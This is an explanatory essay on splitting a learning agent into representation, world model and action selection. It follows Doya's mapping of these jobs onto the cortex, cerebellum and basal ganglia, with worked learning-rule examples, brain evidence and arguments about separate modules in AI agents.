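# Dividing a learning agent into representation, world model and action selection: theory, brain evidence and artificial agents

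## Three ways of learning and three jobs in an agent

A learning agent is a system, living or artificial, that takes in observations, acts on its surroundings and improves with experience. One proposal divides such a system into a part that turns raw input into a compact internal code, a part that predicts what will happen next, and a part that learns from reward which action to take. Doya (1999), in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, matched these parts to three structures of the mammalian brain, and engineers have since built many artificial agents with a similar division. A capable agent may need all three functions without needing a separately trained part for each.

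### The jobs in a single catch

When a child learns to catch a ball, light reaches the eyes as a shifting pattern of intensities, and most of it (sky, grass, the thrower's shirt) is irrelevant to the catch. The child needs a much shorter description of where the ball is, how it is moving and where the hand is. Such a description is a representation, and its content at a given moment is the agent's estimate of the state of the world.

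The child also has to look ahead, because nerves and muscles are slow. In *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review of how people intercept moving targets, Márquez and Treviño (2026) report that processing visual motion takes about 50 to 75 milliseconds and the full loop from eye to corrected arm movement takes 150 to 250. A ball moving at 10 meters per second covers 1.5 to 2.5 meters during that loop, so a hand steered only by where the ball appears to be will usually arrive late. One remedy is a world model, which learns to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Neuroscientists call it a forward model. Definitions in AI vary, but the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) finds that they share the idea of a model that captures the dynamics of the world and computes its next state to support planning.

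The agent must also choose an action, such as moving the hand up or down, now or a moment later. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Most learning agents pair it with a value function, which estimates the total future reward expected from a state. A ball dropping toward a well-placed hand is a state of high value even though nothing rewarding has happened yet. In a common design, a part called the actor holds the policy and another called the critic estimates value.

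These pieces have different names in psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) combined them into one scheme of four components: perception, a reactive policy, a value function and a transition model, which is the world model in the narrow sense just given. The policy and the value function together select actions, so the four components roughly match the three jobs.

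### Teaching signals and update rules

Doya classifies the main kinds of learning by their teaching signal, the information that directs how a learning system changes. Supervised learning uses an error for each output, reinforcement learning uses a single reward number, and unsupervised learning uses only the input.

Supervised learning builds a mapping from inputs to outputs out of examples with known answers. In the simplest case the output y is a weighted sum of the inputs: each input x passes through a connection of strength w, and the system adds up the products. After each example every connection changes by

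Δw = η (d − y) x

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, d is the correct output, y is the output the system produced, x is the activity of the input on that connection, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The rule is derived using calculus and moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error (d − y)². Suppose the system predicts that a ball will land 2.6 meters away and it lands at 3.0, so the error is 0.4. With η at 0.1, a connection whose input was 1 grows by 0.04, and a connection whose input was 0 doesn't change, since it contributed nothing to the error. A system with many outputs receives a separate error for each one, and the sign of that error gives the direction in which to correct the output.

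Reinforcement learning has to manage with less. The child drops the ball, and nothing in that outcome specifies which joint was wrong or by how much. Reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it. The standard remedy for the delay is to learn a value function first. If V is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less, then the value of a state should equal, on average, the reward received on leaving it plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The mismatch is the reward prediction error, which Doya, Kimura and Kawato (2001), in *Neural Mechanisms of Learning and Control*, write in essentially this form:

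δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward just received, V(current) is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, and V(next) is the estimated value of the state it has entered. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the child's estimate is 0.5 while the ball is in the air, a good hand movement leads to a state worth 0.8, and γ is 0.9. No reward has arrived yet, but δ is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.22, so learning can begin before the catch. If the ball then bounces out and the attempt is over, r and V(next) are both zero and δ is −0.8.

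The critic changes each of its weights v by error times input:

Δv = η δ x

where x is the input that was active in the state just left. The actor needs one more factor, because it has to credit the action actually taken:

Δw = η δ (u − ū) x

Here u is the action the agent took and ū is its average action, which differ because the actor's choices are partly random. If the hand went higher than usual, the rule makes a high reach more likely the next time similar inputs occur if δ was positive, and less likely if δ was negative. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that the critic learns to drive δ toward zero, since an accurate forecast leaves no surprise, while the actor learns to favor actions that keep δ as positive as possible. In their design the critic has no direct access to the action and the actor has none to the reward, so the reward affects the actor's choices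 only through δ.

Unsupervised learning has neither a correct answer nor a reward. Its aim is a code y that captures the statistical structure of the input x. One formal version maximizes the mutual information between them, that is, the amount by which knowing y reduces uncertainty about x. Doya's worked example uses a more practical objective, a quantity E that learning should make small:

E = ‖x − Wᵀy‖² + Σ|yᵢ|

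Now x stands for the whole list of inputs and y for the whole list of code units, with yᵢ the activity of unit i. W is the table of connection strengths from inputs to code units, and Wᵀ is the same table used in reverse, to rebuild the input from the code. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the real input and the rebuilt one. The second term adds up the activity of all the code units, ignoring sign, so it penalizes codes in which many units are active at once. This favors sparse codes, which describe a scene with a few apt elements from a large stock.

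Learning then alternates between two steps. With the connections held fixed, the activities in y settle until E stops falling. The connections then change by

ΔW = η (y xᵀ − y yᵀW)

The product y xᵀ strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Donald Hebb proposed this principle for real neurons in 1949, and such rules are called Hebbian. The second product weakens connections more when the code units are more active, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

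The same rule can be rewritten as y (x − Wᵀy)ᵀ, the activity of the code multiplied by the reconstruction error. This has the same form as the supervised rule, error times input, with the code as the input and the original data as the correct answer, so supervised and unsupervised learning are less distinct than their names suggest.

### The next observation as the target

Supervised learning needs correct answers, which people often supply, for example by labeling photographs. A world model can be trained without human labels because the correct answers arrive through the senses. When a child moves a hand and predicts that a ball will touch the palm in a fifth of a second, the eyes and skin register the actual outcome a fifth of a second later. The difference between prediction and outcome gives an error for every predicted quantity. Doya and colleagues describe learning in the cerebellum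 in these terms, with the motor command as the input and the sensory outcome as the target. Because the target arrives after the input has gone, Doya suggests that an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity at each connection, could bridge the gap.

An inverse model, which maps a desired result to the command that would produce it, is harder to train. After a missed catch, the child can see where the hand went but not which command would have put it in the right place, so another part of the system has to provide a target command. For arm movements, Doya suggests that the target could be the output of a slower feedback pathway through the cerebral cortex, which a faster circuit could learn to reproduce.

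AI researchers now usually call the world model's kind of learning self-supervised, because the targets come from the data itself. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe its general form in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A procedure splits each raw sample into an input and a target, and training reduces the average error between the system's output and that target. The target might be a hidden word in a sentence or the later frames of a video. Dupoux and colleagues list both systems that learn to represent images and systems that predict video under "learning from observation".

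This blurs the boundary between the first two modules of the three-part scheme. A network trained to predict the next frame has to encode the present one, and that code may serve as the representation. Sutton makes a similar point when he hesitates to call the transition model a "world model" because much of what an agent models about the world is in its perception component. An acting agent's world model is still distinctive because it takes an action as one of its inputs. The agent can therefore use it to compare the likely results of reaching high and reaching low, which it could not do with a code for the present scene alone. Even so, the terms "unsupervised" and "supervised" no longer separate the two modules as cleanly as they seemed to in 1999.

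### Cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the cerebrum, the largest part of the human brain. Most of it has six layers of cells, and it has distinct areas for vision, touch, movement, language and other functions. The effects of damage therefore depend on its location. Injury to the visual area at the back of the head can cause blindness in part of the field of view, injury to the motor area causes weakness or paralysis, and injury to language areas causes aphasia, which is difficulty producing or understanding speech. Traditional accounts attribute perception, thought and voluntary action to the cortex. However, the match between area and ability is not rigid. Fiez and Stoodley (2024) point out in *Small but Mighty* that people with damage confined to one classical language region in the frontal part of the cortex tend to recover their speech.

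The cerebellum lies at the back of the head, partly under the cerebrum. It takes up about 10% of the brain's volume but holds about 80% of its neurons, according to *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning* (Kim, Heck and Sillitoe, 2024). Patients with cerebellar damage can still move, but they stumble, slur their speech and have trouble controlling their eyes, because the damage disrupts the timing and coordination of movement. For most of the twentieth century, researchers thought the cerebellum's job was balance and smooth movement. The review *The cognitive cerebellum* dates the change of view to the 1990s, when studies of patients with injuries limited to the cerebellum also found disturbances of thought and emotion.

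The basal ganglia are a group of connected structures deep beneath the cortex. The largest input structure, the striatum, receives signals from the cortex, and the group sends output back to the cortex through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. The best-known disease of the basal ganglia is Parkinson's. Neurons that supply the striatum with the chemical messenger dopamine progressively die, and patients develop tremor at rest, stiffness, slowness and particular difficulty starting voluntary movements (Chereau and Underwood, 2026, *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us*). Researchers therefore long associated these structures with motor control and action selection. *Updates and discussions about basal ganglia and their circuits* (Cavalcanti, Nascimento-Júnior and colleagues, 2026) also links them to cognition, motivation, reward and emotion.

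The cerebellum and the basal ganglia are both now implicated in far more than movement, so describing what each is for no longer distinguishes them well. Doya therefore asked how each structure learns instead.

### Functions, learning rules and hardware

The three-part proposal makes three claims that can be true or false separately. The claim about functions is that a capable agent encodes its input, predicts and chooses. The claim about learning rules is that it learns these abilities from different teaching signals. The claim about hardware is that each ability has its own module, a part with its own adjustable connections and limited links to the rest.

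Sutton's survey of disciplines gives the claim about functions some support. Engineers often train perception and policy together on one final objective, a practice called end-to-end training, and Sutton holds that both functions generally remain identifiable even then. He also concedes that few agents contain all four of his components in fully developed form. Of the three functions, prediction has the weakest support. *Catching What We Can't See*, a study of people catching fly balls hidden for part of their flight, recounts a long dispute over whether visual feedback or prediction mainly guides the hand. A person running to intercept a target can succeed by keeping its bearing angle constant, without computing any future position. Márquez and Treviño describe legged robots that were trained by reward alone, over millions of simulated episodes, and given no forward model. These robots can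 walk on rough ground, recover from falls and kick a ball. Behavior that looks predictive is therefore weak evidence for a world model. However, the robots don't show that prediction is unnecessary, since training may have built some implicit prediction into the policy's connections.

The claim about learning rules can be false even when the claim about functions is true. In an agent trained end to end on reward, one objective shapes both the visual code and the choice of action. Different rules also do not require separate hardware, since a single network can learn from reconstruction errors, prediction errors and reward at once, with all three adjusting the same connections. Conversely, the actor and critic described above are separate parts with their own weights, but they learn from the same δ.

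Each kind of evidence therefore bears on some of these claims more than on others. An injury to the cerebellum that spoils the timing of a catch is evidence about where a function is located, but it does not show which learning rule the brain uses. Recordings of an error signal arriving at a neuron bear on the rule only if the signal also changes the neuron's connections in the way the rule requires. Removing the world model from an artificial agent tests whether that agent needs one for the task, but cannot establish that an animal has one. Márquez and Treviño similarly warn that, in research on interception, a formal model may fit a regularity in behavior well without identifying the circuit that produces it.

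## Doya's 1999 proposal and how its modules combine

Doya built the proposal from theories that other researchers had developed for individual brain structures. Theories of the cerebellum as a learning machine dated from around 1970, while the comparison of the basal ganglia to an actor and a critic was only a few years old. James Houk and Steven Wise had come closest to a combined theory in 1995, when they described the basal ganglia as recognizing contexts, the cerebellum as generating patterns of activity and the cerebral cortex as storing information. They also mentioned that the three structures seem to learn in different ways, but used this only to support their proposed roles for the structures.

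Doya distinguished brain structures mainly by how they learn. His argument starts from anatomy. Each structure has a characteristic circuit that repeats throughout it, which suggests that each specializes in one kind of computation. But different patches of the same structure connect to different parts of the brain. A patch of cerebellum whose output reaches the eye muscles would serve eye movement, while a patch with the same circuit whose output reaches the frontal cortex could serve reasoning. One learning method can therefore serve many purposes, which would explain why the cerebellum is involved in both movement and thought.

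Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, argue that the cerebellum's uniform anatomy does not imply uniform computation. The same hardware can run different algorithms, and the inputs to different regions of the cerebellum range from raw sensory signals to the output of the most abstract cortical areas. They would be surprised if one theory covered all these regions. They agree with Doya that the small circuit around each output cell of the cerebellum suits supervised learning, but at the level of whole structures they reject the three-way classification and propose that cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia all take part in reinforcement learning.

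### The cerebellum and its error signal

The cerebellum receives two kinds of input, mossy fibers and climbing fibers. Mossy fibers carry signals from the senses and the cerebral cortex to granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous. The granule cells' own fibers, called parallel fibers, run through the flat, fan-shaped branches of the Purkinje cells, the only output cells of the cerebellum's outer layer. Each Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 parallel fibers but only one climbing fiber. The climbing fiber comes from the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, and winds around the Purkinje cell's branches, making contact almost everywhere.

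Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, interpreted this lopsided arrangement as a way to learn skills by rehearsal. While a person practices, the cerebral cortex commands each small piece of a movement, and the command also fires a climbing fiber. At the same time, the parallel fibers carry information about the context, such as the positions of the limbs, to the Purkinje cell. The cell learns to recognize that context, and later the context alone is enough to trigger the next piece of the movement.

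This works only if similar contexts don't get confused, and Marr proposed that the granule cells keep them distinct. Each granule cell responds to a particular small combination of active mossy fibers. If two situations share 80% of their active mossy fibers, they share only about 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the combinations of four. The patterns on the parallel fibers are therefore easier to tell apart than the mossy fiber patterns that produced them.

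Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, independently reached much the same theory as Marr by comparing the cerebellum to the perceptron, an early artificial network that learns to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In a computer simulation that spread 20 mossy fiber signals over 2,000 granule cells, with about 1% of the cells allowed to fire, two very similar inputs became easy to distinguish. Marr and Albus disagreed about how learning changes the connections from parallel fibers to Purkinje cells. Marr predicted that a connection would strengthen when its parallel fiber and the climbing fiber fired together, while Albus argued that learning would be stable only if these connections mainly weakened.

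*Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum* (Albus, 1989) reports that experiments settled this point in favor of weakening. In 1982 Masao Ito and coworkers found that parallel fiber connections undergo long-term depression, a lasting loss of strength, when both inputs are active together. Ito had also proposed that the cerebellum sits on a side path and corrects the work of other circuits, whereas Marr and Albus had it controlling movement by itself.

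Weakening may seem an odd way to learn a response, but Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they contact. If a Purkinje cell fires at rate y, its effect downstream is −y. Let d be the effect that would have been correct. The error is then d − (−y), or d + y, and Kawato and colleagues show that the squared error falls fastest when each connection changes by

Δw = −η (d + y) x

where x is the activity of the parallel fiber. This is the ordinary supervised rule with its sign reversed. Suppose the correct effect is −2 and the cell fires at 3, so that it inhibits too much. The error is 1, the active connections weaken, and the firing rate falls toward 2. Climbing fibers fire about once a second at rest. If they speed up when the error is positive and fall silent when it is negative, depression handles the first case. The second needs connections to strengthen when parallel fibers are active and the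 climbing fiber is not, and later experiments found that they do.

The rule works only if the climbing fiber carries the right error to the right cell. Doya cited recordings in which climbing fiber activity tracked the slip of an image across the retina during eye movements, and others that linked it to errors at the end of a reach. Doya acknowledged a dispute over whether depression at these connections was the main basis of cerebellar learning. Researchers have since found reward-related signals in the cerebellum, and *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* (2025) reinterprets the same circuit as a reinforcement learning system.

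### The basal ganglia as critic and actor

Reinforcement learning suits an agent that must learn without always having a knowledgeable teacher (Barto, 1995, *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*). In the same year, Houk, Adams and Barto matched the actor and the critic of an actor-critic learner to two compartments of the striatum, and Doya adopted this scheme.

The two compartments, called striosomes and matrix, both receive input from the cortex. Striosomes project to midbrain neurons that release dopamine, while the matrix projects to the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, which influence the cortex through the thalamus. The dopamine neurons project back to both compartments. An actor-critic learner needs the same layout, since the critic's estimate helps to produce the error that trains both the critic and the actor. Striosomes would therefore be the critic and the matrix the actor,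 with dopamine carrying the error δ.

The strongest evidence for the dopamine part of the scheme came from recordings in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired when an animal received an unexpected reward, and after training they fired at the cue that predicted the reward. Plasticity in the striatum also fitted the scheme. When input from the cortex coincides with activity in a striatal cell, the connection between them weakens if dopamine is present without a burst and strengthens if a burst arrives. The change therefore depends on the input, the cell's activity and dopamine, and the actor's learning rule also multiplies three factors.

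In 2001 Doya and colleagues changed the actor's job slightly. The matrix now learned an action value Q for each possible action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, and the output pathway picked among the actions with probability

P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ)

The sum runs over all the candidate actions, and β sets how strongly the choice favors the best one. With two actions worth 2 and 1 and β equal to 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time and explores the other the rest of the time.

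Doya and colleagues admitted that nobody had shown how the circuit calculates the difference between the values of successive states, which is needed to compute δ. Other models could also explain the dopamine recordings. The evidence for the division between critic and actor was therefore mostly the wiring, which fits the theory but does not show what each compartment computes.

### The cortex and what it supplies

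Doya's case for the cortex was the shortest. Cells in the visual cortex respond best to particular features, such as an edge at a certain angle, and experiments on cats in 1970 had shown that early visual experience changes which angles the cells respond to best. Connections between cortical cells follow a roughly Hebbian rule, and they weaken when an input arrives but the receiving cell does not respond. Cortical cells also have dense recurrent connections, which Doya linked to the step in sparse coding where the activities of the code settle before the connections change.

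All this is compatible with unsupervised learning, but it is weaker evidence than an identified error signal would be. A Hebbian change at one connection doesn't show whether reward or error signals elsewhere in the network determine what it learns.

Cortical areas convert information from one form to another, for example from a target's position in the visual field to its position relative to the body. This seems to overlap with the cerebellum's role if the cerebellum also learns mappings, but Doya argued that the two structures compute them differently. A cortical circuit exchanges signals over several rounds until it settles on an output that depends on context, whereas the cerebellum's nearly one-way circuit computes its output directly from the current input. The cerebellum could therefore hold a fast copy of a mapping that the cortex had worked out slowly.

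In 1999 Doya knew of no direct anatomical links between the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, so in all of the designs that follow, the two exchange information through the cortex, which represents the state of the world and of the body in a form that both can use. Researchers have since traced some direct links.

### Choosing an action without a world model

The simplest arrangement needs only the cortex and the basal ganglia. The cortex encodes the current state, and the actor and critic in the striatum choose an action and learn from its outcome. Doya called this reactive selection, because the agent responds to the present state without predicting the next.

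Such an agent can learn quickly only if the cortex supplies a suitable code. Doya and colleagues showed how much this matters with a robot that learned to stand up from the floor. It had three rigid segments and two joints, and was rewarded for the height of its head and penalized for tumbling. The designers gave the upper level of its controller a coarse description of the body that included the position of the center of mass relative to the foot. The robot succeeded after about 750 trials in simulation and another 150 on the real machine, several times faster than with simple reinforcement learning. The result favors a good representation and a hierarchy of controllers, but because the designers chose the representation by hand, it is not evidence that an unsupervised learner would have found it.

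### Testing an action before taking it

Adding the cerebellum allows predictive selection. The cortex holds the present state x and a candidate action u. The world model F, which Doya placed in the cerebellum, predicts the state that the action would produce. A reward model R predicts the immediate reward, and the basal ganglia estimate the value V of the predicted state. The candidate's score is

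δ* = R(x, u) + γV(F(x, u)) − V(x)

This has the same form as the reward prediction error, but every term is available before the agent moves.

Suppose the current state has a value of 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Action A would bring a reward of 1 and lead to a state with a value of 6, while action B would bring a reward of 2 and lead to a state with a value of 2.

| Action | Predicted reward | Value of predicted next state | Score |
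|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = +1.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −1.2 |

The agent chooses A, although B gives twice the immediate reward. It would choose B only if it discounted future rewards heavily, with γ below 0.25. A reactive agent might have had to try B and get a prediction error of −1.2 before learning to avoid it. Choosing by prediction, however, requires an accurate world model. If the model wrongly predicted that B also led to the state worth 6, B would score +2.4 and the agent would choose it.

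The score of +1.4 also reveals that the agent's values have not settled. For an agent that always acts in the best way, the Bellman equation, a central result of the theory of optimal control, requires that

V(x) = max over u of [R(x, u) + γV(F(x, u))]

If A is the best action available and the other estimates are correct, the current state should be worth 6.4, not 5. Once the values satisfy the equation in every state, the best action in each state scores zero and any worse action scores below zero.

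Doya suggested that the brain runs this test on one candidate action at a time and accepts the first that is good enough. This saves effort but can miss a better action that would have been tested later. Doya suggested that the process might take place in a loop between the outer part of the cerebellum and the frontal areas of the cortex, because both become active when people imagine moving or do mental arithmetic. The front part of the basal ganglia would then evaluate the imagined outcomes.

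In this scheme, dopamine carries δ for real outcomes and δ* for imagined ones, and it also changes the connections in the striatum. Unless the brain deliberately learned from imagined experience, it would need some way to stop an imagined disappointment from training the striatum as a real one does. Doya did not say how the circuit would distinguish the two signals.

### Following the slope of value

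An arm can push with any force within its range, so an agent cannot test every option separately. For such cases Doya used calculus to find the action at which a slight change would no longer improve the score. If effort has a cost that grows with the square of the command, the best command in one dimension is approximately

u = (γ / c) × (slope of V) × (effect of u on the state)

where c sets the cost of effort. The slope of V, supplied by the basal ganglia, indicates which direction of movement would raise the value most. The effect of u, supplied by the cerebellum, indicates how far a unit of command moves the body. Suppose that value rises by 2 for every meter the hand moves up, that one unit of command lifts the hand by 0.1 meters, that γ is 0.9 and that c is 0.5. The best command is then 0.36. With several muscles and joints, the slope and the effect become lists and tables of numbers,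 but the logic doesn't change.

Doya was unsure whether the basal ganglia could calculate such a slope, but they might approximate it by tracking how value changes as the body moves.

Doya and colleagues tested the method on a standard control problem. A 1-meter pole hung from a cart on a 4.8-meter track, and the learner had to swing it upright by pushing the cart with at most 10 newtons of force. The reward was the height of the pole's tip. A learner without a world model needed about 2,700 trials, and one that used the slope of value and a world model needed about 800. Because the faster learner had both advantages, the comparison doesn't show how much the world model contributed by itself. It also doesn't test the claim about hardware, because the advantage came from having and using a model, regardless of which part of the system stored it.

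### Other uses of a world model

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its current state, but real senses are delayed and noisy, and they miss some things entirely. A world model can help by calculating where a ball should be now from its last sensed position. It can do the same for the hand, using the commands the brain has sent since. For such estimates, engineers commonly use a Smith predictor, which compensates for a known delay, or a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with incoming measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Doya suggested that the cerebellum and cortex together perform a similar calculation.

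Prediction also helps an agent separate the effects of its own movements from events in the world. Doya and colleagues mention brain imaging findings that suggest the cerebellum helps cancel the sensation when people try to tickle themselves. Subtracting the predicted touch from the felt touch leaves little sensation.

An agent can also practice in its world model instead of the real world. It imagines a state, lets its policy choose an action, predicts the result and updates its values and policy from the imagined error. It can then learn from few real attempts, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences. But the danger in the worked example is worse here, because an agent that trains inside a faulty model can become skilled at a task that exists only in the model. Doya warned that success depends strongly on the model's accuracy.

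Finally, an agent can perform a skill without using the whole network that was needed to learn it. Predictive selection is slow and requires communication among all three structures. Once the agent reliably takes the same action in the same state, that action can serve as the correct answer for a supervised learner. Doya proposed that the cerebellum learns these state-action pairings, which would allow quick reactions and free the rest of the brain for new tasks. He extended the idea to thought, where a student might at first search for the right sequence of arithmetic steps and later go directly from the problem to the answer.

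For movement, copying runs into the problem of training an inverse model. As Wolpert (1998) noted in a review written with Miall and Kawato, errors that the senses detect must first become errors in the motor command. Doya and colleagues describe a solution that Kawato had devised, called feedback error learning. A simple feedback controller corrects the movement in proportion to the error, and a learned controller, G, adds a command based on the goal alone:

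total command = G(goal) + K × (goal − actual position)

The feedback controller's output also serves as the error signal for G. Suppose the goal is 10, the hand is at 8 and K is 0.5. The feedback controller adds a command of 1, and G learns from it to push harder next time in that situation. As G improves, the hand stays closer to its target and the feedback controller's output shrinks. When that output reaches zero, G has become an inverse model of the arm. The method works if the feedback controller pushes in at least roughly the right direction. Engineers have used the method to control a robot arm driven by air pressure, for which standard feedback control failed because of long delays.

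### What brain imaging showed in 1999

The reactive and predictive designs use different circuits, so Doya looked for signs of them in published brain scans of people learning sequences of movements, usually button presses. In implicit learning, people pressed buttons in response to cues and became faster when the order changed from random to regular, even if they noticed no pattern. In trial-and-error learning, they had to search for the correct order. Doya expected the implicit task to need only reactive selection, and the trial-and-error task to benefit from predicting the outcomes of earlier mistakes.

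The paper's list of results gives the following counts of studies that found activity in each area.

| Task | Prefrontal cortex | Premotor areas | Basal ganglia | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit learning (5 studies) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trial-and-error learning (4 studies) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Doya matched the basal ganglia activity during implicit learning to the reactive design, and the prefrontal and premotor activity during trial-and-error learning to the predictive one. Prefrontal activity does distinguish the two tasks. Activity in the cerebellum, which should hold the world model, does not, since two studies of each kind reported it. The basal ganglia should evaluate outcomes in both designs, but only one of the four trial-and-error studies reported activity there. A missing result may mean only that the signal was too weak or that the scan didn't cover the structure. Even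 so, the pattern supports an extra role for the frontal cortex in deliberate search more than it supports the division of labor among the three structures.

Stronger activity in two areas at once would not have shown what each one does either. The cerebellum and the basal ganglia both form loops with the cortex, and connected areas tend to become active together, so one structure may be active because the other is. Doya gave this at the start of the paper as a reason why observing activity alone cannot separate the structures' roles. A scan also measures an area's activity, not the signal that changes its connections. The two tasks differ in other ways too, since searching for a sequence takes attention, memory and tolerance of mistakes.

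Interfering with a structure gives firmer evidence. Doya and colleagues describe experiments in which Okihide Hikosaka's group used drugs to block parts of the basal ganglia. The front part mattered mainly for learning new sequences and the rear part for performing familiar ones. The proposed explanation is that the loop through the front part would represent a sequence by target positions, which makes it easy to learn, and the loop through the rear part by body movements, which makes it fast to perform.

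An experiment on people supported part of this account. After long practice on a button sequence, participants did better when they made the same finger movements toward new positions than when they reached the old positions with different fingers. A network model with both representations reproduced many of the findings, including the effects of the drugs. These results show that the basal ganglia do not work as a single unit and that the form of the cortical code affects what the basal ganglia learn. They provide less evidence about what the cerebellum contributes.

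### What assembles the modules

The proposal offers several useful ways to connect the modules, but no mechanism for choosing among them. When someone meets a new task, the brain has to select which patches of cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia work together, and whether they react, predict or run a stored skill. Doya raised this problem under the heading "Who decides the architecture?" but had no firm answer. Inherited wiring determines which areas can communicate, but it cannot specify the network for a skill that no ancestor had. Psychologists had attributed the selection to a central executive without explaining how it works or where it is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had shown that simple rules can activate the right modules without central control, but in many such robots the designers fixed the rules in advance. Doya leaned toward the idea that competition within the cortex selects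 the modules, which Houk and Wise had also proposed.

A related problem is how to choose settings such as the learning rate, the amount of random exploration and the discount factor. The best values depend on the task, so a brain cannot fix them at birth. Doya suggested that chemical messengers that spread widely through the brain, such as serotonin and noradrenaline, might adjust them, but said the question was still open.

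By 2001 Doya and colleagues had a partial solution to the selection problem, a design called MOSAIC. It relies on the fact that an agent can try only one controller at a time but can check many predictions at once. Each controller in the system therefore has its own world model as a partner. All the models predict what will happen next, and each pair's share of control depends on its squared prediction error E:

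λᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

Here λᵢ is pair i's share, the sum runs over all pairs, and σ sets how sharply the system favors the best predictor. If two models have errors of 1 and 4 and σ is 1, the first pair gets about 82% of control and the second 18%. The shares also scale how much each pair learns, so a pair that predicts well in a given situation learns more about it and gradually specializes in it.

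Doya and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. After about 100 trials, one of the two pairs had specialized in the lower half of the swing and the other in the upper half. The first made the hanging position unstable, and the second took over near the top and balanced the pendulum there. The team also connected the idea to brain scans of people who learned to use computer mice that moved the cursor in rotated directions. Much of the cerebellum was active at first, but with practice the activity shrank to small spots, and two kinds of altered mouse produced different sets of spots.

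MOSAIC selects among pairs of predictors and controllers within an arrangement that its designers fixed in advance. It can recognize that a familiar tool or situation has returned. But a low prediction error shows only that a model fits the situation. It doesn't determine whether the agent should react at once, compare imagined actions first or use a stored skill. In the pendulum experiment, the researchers made that decision themselves.

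## Arguments for and against separate modules

Doya based his case for three modules on brain anatomy. AI researchers have also defended a division of labor on general grounds, and their best-known argument is about how much a system can learn from one example.

### How much information an example supplies

One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers, and ten bits pick out one possibility among about a thousand. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) gives rough estimates of how much information three kinds of learning supply. Reinforcement learning supplies a few bits for some samples, supervised learning supplies 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and self-supervised learning supplies millions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compares self-supervised learning to a cake, supervised learning to its icing and reinforcement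 learning to the cherry on top.

A label that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories carries at most 10 bits. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits to store, so a system that predicts the whole image has that many bits to get right. A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit, and less when one result is nearly certain. A learner that succeeds in 1% of its attempts gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

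Animals that learn from success face similar limits. A cat shut in a puzzle box might try several hundred actions in five minutes before one opens the door. In *Learning fast and slow*, Meister (2022) estimates that finding the right action means learning about 8 bits, and that animals master such boxes after 5 to 20 successes. That is roughly 0.4 to 1.6 bits per success.

The argument matters most for large systems, because a network with billions of connections needs a lot of information to set them. According to Synced (2019), an AI news site, LeCun said that the more information a machine has to predict, the larger it can be.

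But the number of bits in a signal is a poor measure of how much useful information it contains. A screen of random static contains the maximum number of bits, yet an agent can learn nothing from predicting it. Dawid and LeCun concede that decisions usually require only the details relevant to the task. A reward contains few bits, but they all concern the task. Rewards can also be made more informative, since a graded score carries more information than a pass or fail, and a critic turns one delayed reward into an error signal at every step.

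The gap would probably remain after these corrections. If only one in a thousand of that image's bits were useful, it would still supply more than 1,500 useful bits. The argument is therefore a good reason to learn mostly from prediction, but it only weakly supports separate hardware, because one network can learn from all three signals.

### Leaving reward less to search

Credit assignment is the problem of finding which of many choices produced a result. If a hundred muscles vary at once, the actor adjusts them all using the same single error, δ, so for any one muscle the effects of the other 99 are noise.

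Dupoux and colleagues point out that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of independent ways a body can move, and that bodies in robotics and animation have roughly 200 to 300 of these. For example, if each of ten joints can bend, straighten or stay still, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If the agent has learned by observation to move the joints in three coordinated groups, only 3³, or 27, remain. Dupoux and colleagues therefore want the agent to learn compact codes for states and actions from observation, so that reinforcement learning has a small space to search. They cite CURL, in which self-supervised learning turned raw pixels into a compact code. A reinforcement learner using that code performed about as well as one given hand-coded descriptions of the state.

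However, when a network is trained end to end with reward, the training algorithm uses calculus to compute how each connection affected the chosen action, so trial and error has to find a better action rather than a better value for each connection separately. Reward alone was enough to train the legged robots that Márquez and Treviño describe, which practiced in simulation. The argument for separate modules is therefore stronger where practice is slow or dangerous than where it can easily be simulated. The argument also doesn't require a permanent division, since engineers can train a network by prediction first and then use reward to adjust all of it.

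### One model for many goals

In Doya's score for a candidate action, a new goal changes the reward model R and the value function V. The world model F stays the same, because a door opens the same way whether the agent wants to leave the room or let in air. An agent with a good world model should therefore need little practice when its goal changes. LeCun's example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours and knows that snow is slippery without ever having driven on it.

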